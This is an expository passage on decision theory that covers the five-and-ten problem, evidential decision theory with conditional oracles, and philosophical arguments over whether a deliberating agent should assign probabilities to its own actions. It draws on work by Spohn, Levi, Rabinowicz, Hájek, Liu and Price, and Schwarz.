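*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* proposes a way to get the right answer without actually exploring. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by their conditional expected payoffs. The agent can query a conditional oracle, an idealized device that compares conditional probabilities, including probabilities about the agent itself. The agent asks the oracle which bill gives a better chance of success, conditional on taking it, and acts on the answer.

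An ordinary oracle could give any answer about a bill that the agent never takes, so the agent could get stuck with the $5. The proposal requires the oracle's answers to agree with the limit of situations that get closer and closer to the actual one, in which every possible answer has some probability. In those situations the agent sometimes takes each bill, so both conditional probabilities are defined, and the $10 is always better. The post proves that an oracle meeting this requirement exists, and that the agent takes the $10 with probability 1.

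A comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* identifies a serious problem when there are three actions. The proposal splits a three-way choice between two agents. Suppose the first can accept a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between payoffs of 0.5 and 1. The first could always pass control and the second could always choose 0.5, even though 1 is available.

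This can happen because the two agents' mistakes may be linked in the nearby situations. Suppose the first agent has already accepted 0 in nine out of ten cases where the second would choose 1. The expected payoff conditional on the second agent's choosing 1 is then only 0.1, so 0.5 looks better. The first agent never accepts 0, but the possibility that it could still makes choosing 1 look worse. The nearby situations provide positivity but don't rule out confounding.

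Another commenter is skeptical of basing a decision theory on a black box. The chicken rule also doesn't transfer easily to oracles. If an agent could ask whether its probability of taking an action was exactly zero, it could take the action only when the answer was yes. This would create a version of the liar paradox, because either answer would make itself false.

### Are conditional probabilities enough when an agent learns from itself?

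Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own actions can treat conditional probabilities as causal effects. They give the example of an athlete whose health affects both whether they shoot and whether they score. A coach who doesn't know about an injury may misjudge the effect of shooting, but the athlete knows about it and can take it into account. In general, if X includes every direct cause of an action A, then

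P(outcome | X, A = a) = P(outcome | X, do(A = a)),

where do(A = a) means that an outside intervention sets the action to a.

This addresses confounding, but the left side is defined only if the agent sometimes takes action a when X holds. If the agent is deterministic and X contains every cause of its choice, X determines the choice, so every other action has a propensity of zero. Conditioning on X therefore removes positivity along with confounding, much as recording severity did in the clinic. Random exploration solves this problem if the random draw affects only the action, because the agent can then leave the draw out of X. Many video games and robot tasks meet that condition, but the security guard's job doesn't.

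### Should an agent assign probabilities to its own options?

The five-and-ten problem begins with an agent that is certain what it will do. Some philosophers argue that an agent shouldn't assign any probabilities to its options while it is still deciding, including zero or one. *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (Spohn 1977) gives two reasons. First, such probabilities play no part in the decision, which depends only on what would follow from each act and how much the agent would like it. Second, they don't show up in the agent's bets, which theorists usually use to measure degrees of belief.

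Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that pays $1 if it takes the $10 bill. If the bet costs 99 cents, the agent can buy it, take the $10 and make a cent on the bet. It would pay any price below $1, because it controls the result. We can therefore infer from the price which bill the agent prefers, but not the probability it assigned, before the offer, to taking that bill.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) develops the betting argument further. If betting rates measure belief, the agent must be certain that it will take the $10. Taking the $5 is then no longer a serious possibility, so the agent has nothing left to choose between. Levi claims only that such probabilities can't help the agent evaluate its options, not that having them is incoherent.

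Rabinowicz criticizes these arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). As Levi reports the objection, an agent that doubts whether it will perform an act may reject a bet on that act considered by itself, even if it would like to take the bet and perform the act together. Levi replies that an agent choosing between acts can guarantee that it does both, and that an agent that can't guarantee this is predicting its behavior rather than deliberating.

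In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek also rejects the ban on probabilities for one's own options. One of his objections is that the gaps would spread to other events. If you are choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and your wife will worry only if you go to Iraq, you couldn't assign a probability to her worrying either. Spohn accepts this kind of consequence.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a limited version of the ban. They compare a deliberating agent to an airport arrivals board that is being updated. The board may still hold the old arrival time, but nobody should rely on it until the update finishes. Meanwhile, an onlooker can reasonably say that the agent has a 70% chance of taking the $10. On this view, a propensity is useful to an analyst studying someone else's choices, but the person choosing doesn't need one.

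Spohn favors a model that starts with a separate probability distribution for the consequences of each act. Calculating the expected payoff of taking the $10 then doesn't require dividing by the probability of taking it, so 0/0 never arises. Potential outcomes are similar, since Y(B) is defined whether or not a patient gets B. But Spohn's model doesn't supply the probabilities it starts with. Replying to Kokotajlo, Demski says that taking conditional probabilities as basic helps somewhat, but that getting good answers from them requires already knowing enough about the situation's structure.

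The ban would also be hard to enforce in a program that can read its own source code. A standard Bayesian agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and for a deterministic program those truths include which action it will choose. The designer would have to keep the agent from deducing its choice or from using that deduction.

Schwarz describes a robot designed in roughly this way. It chooses among basic motor commands, and its database contains the likely effects of each command but nothing about what makes the robot issue it. The robot tries commands at random early in its life and learns, for example, that one of them usually raises its left arm. It can then predict what that command would do now, even if it is certain not to use it. The prediction is reliable if the arm still works the same way, because the reason for a command doesn't affect how the arm moves. The reason might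 affect how an interviewer responds, though, if the interviewer has read the robot's program.
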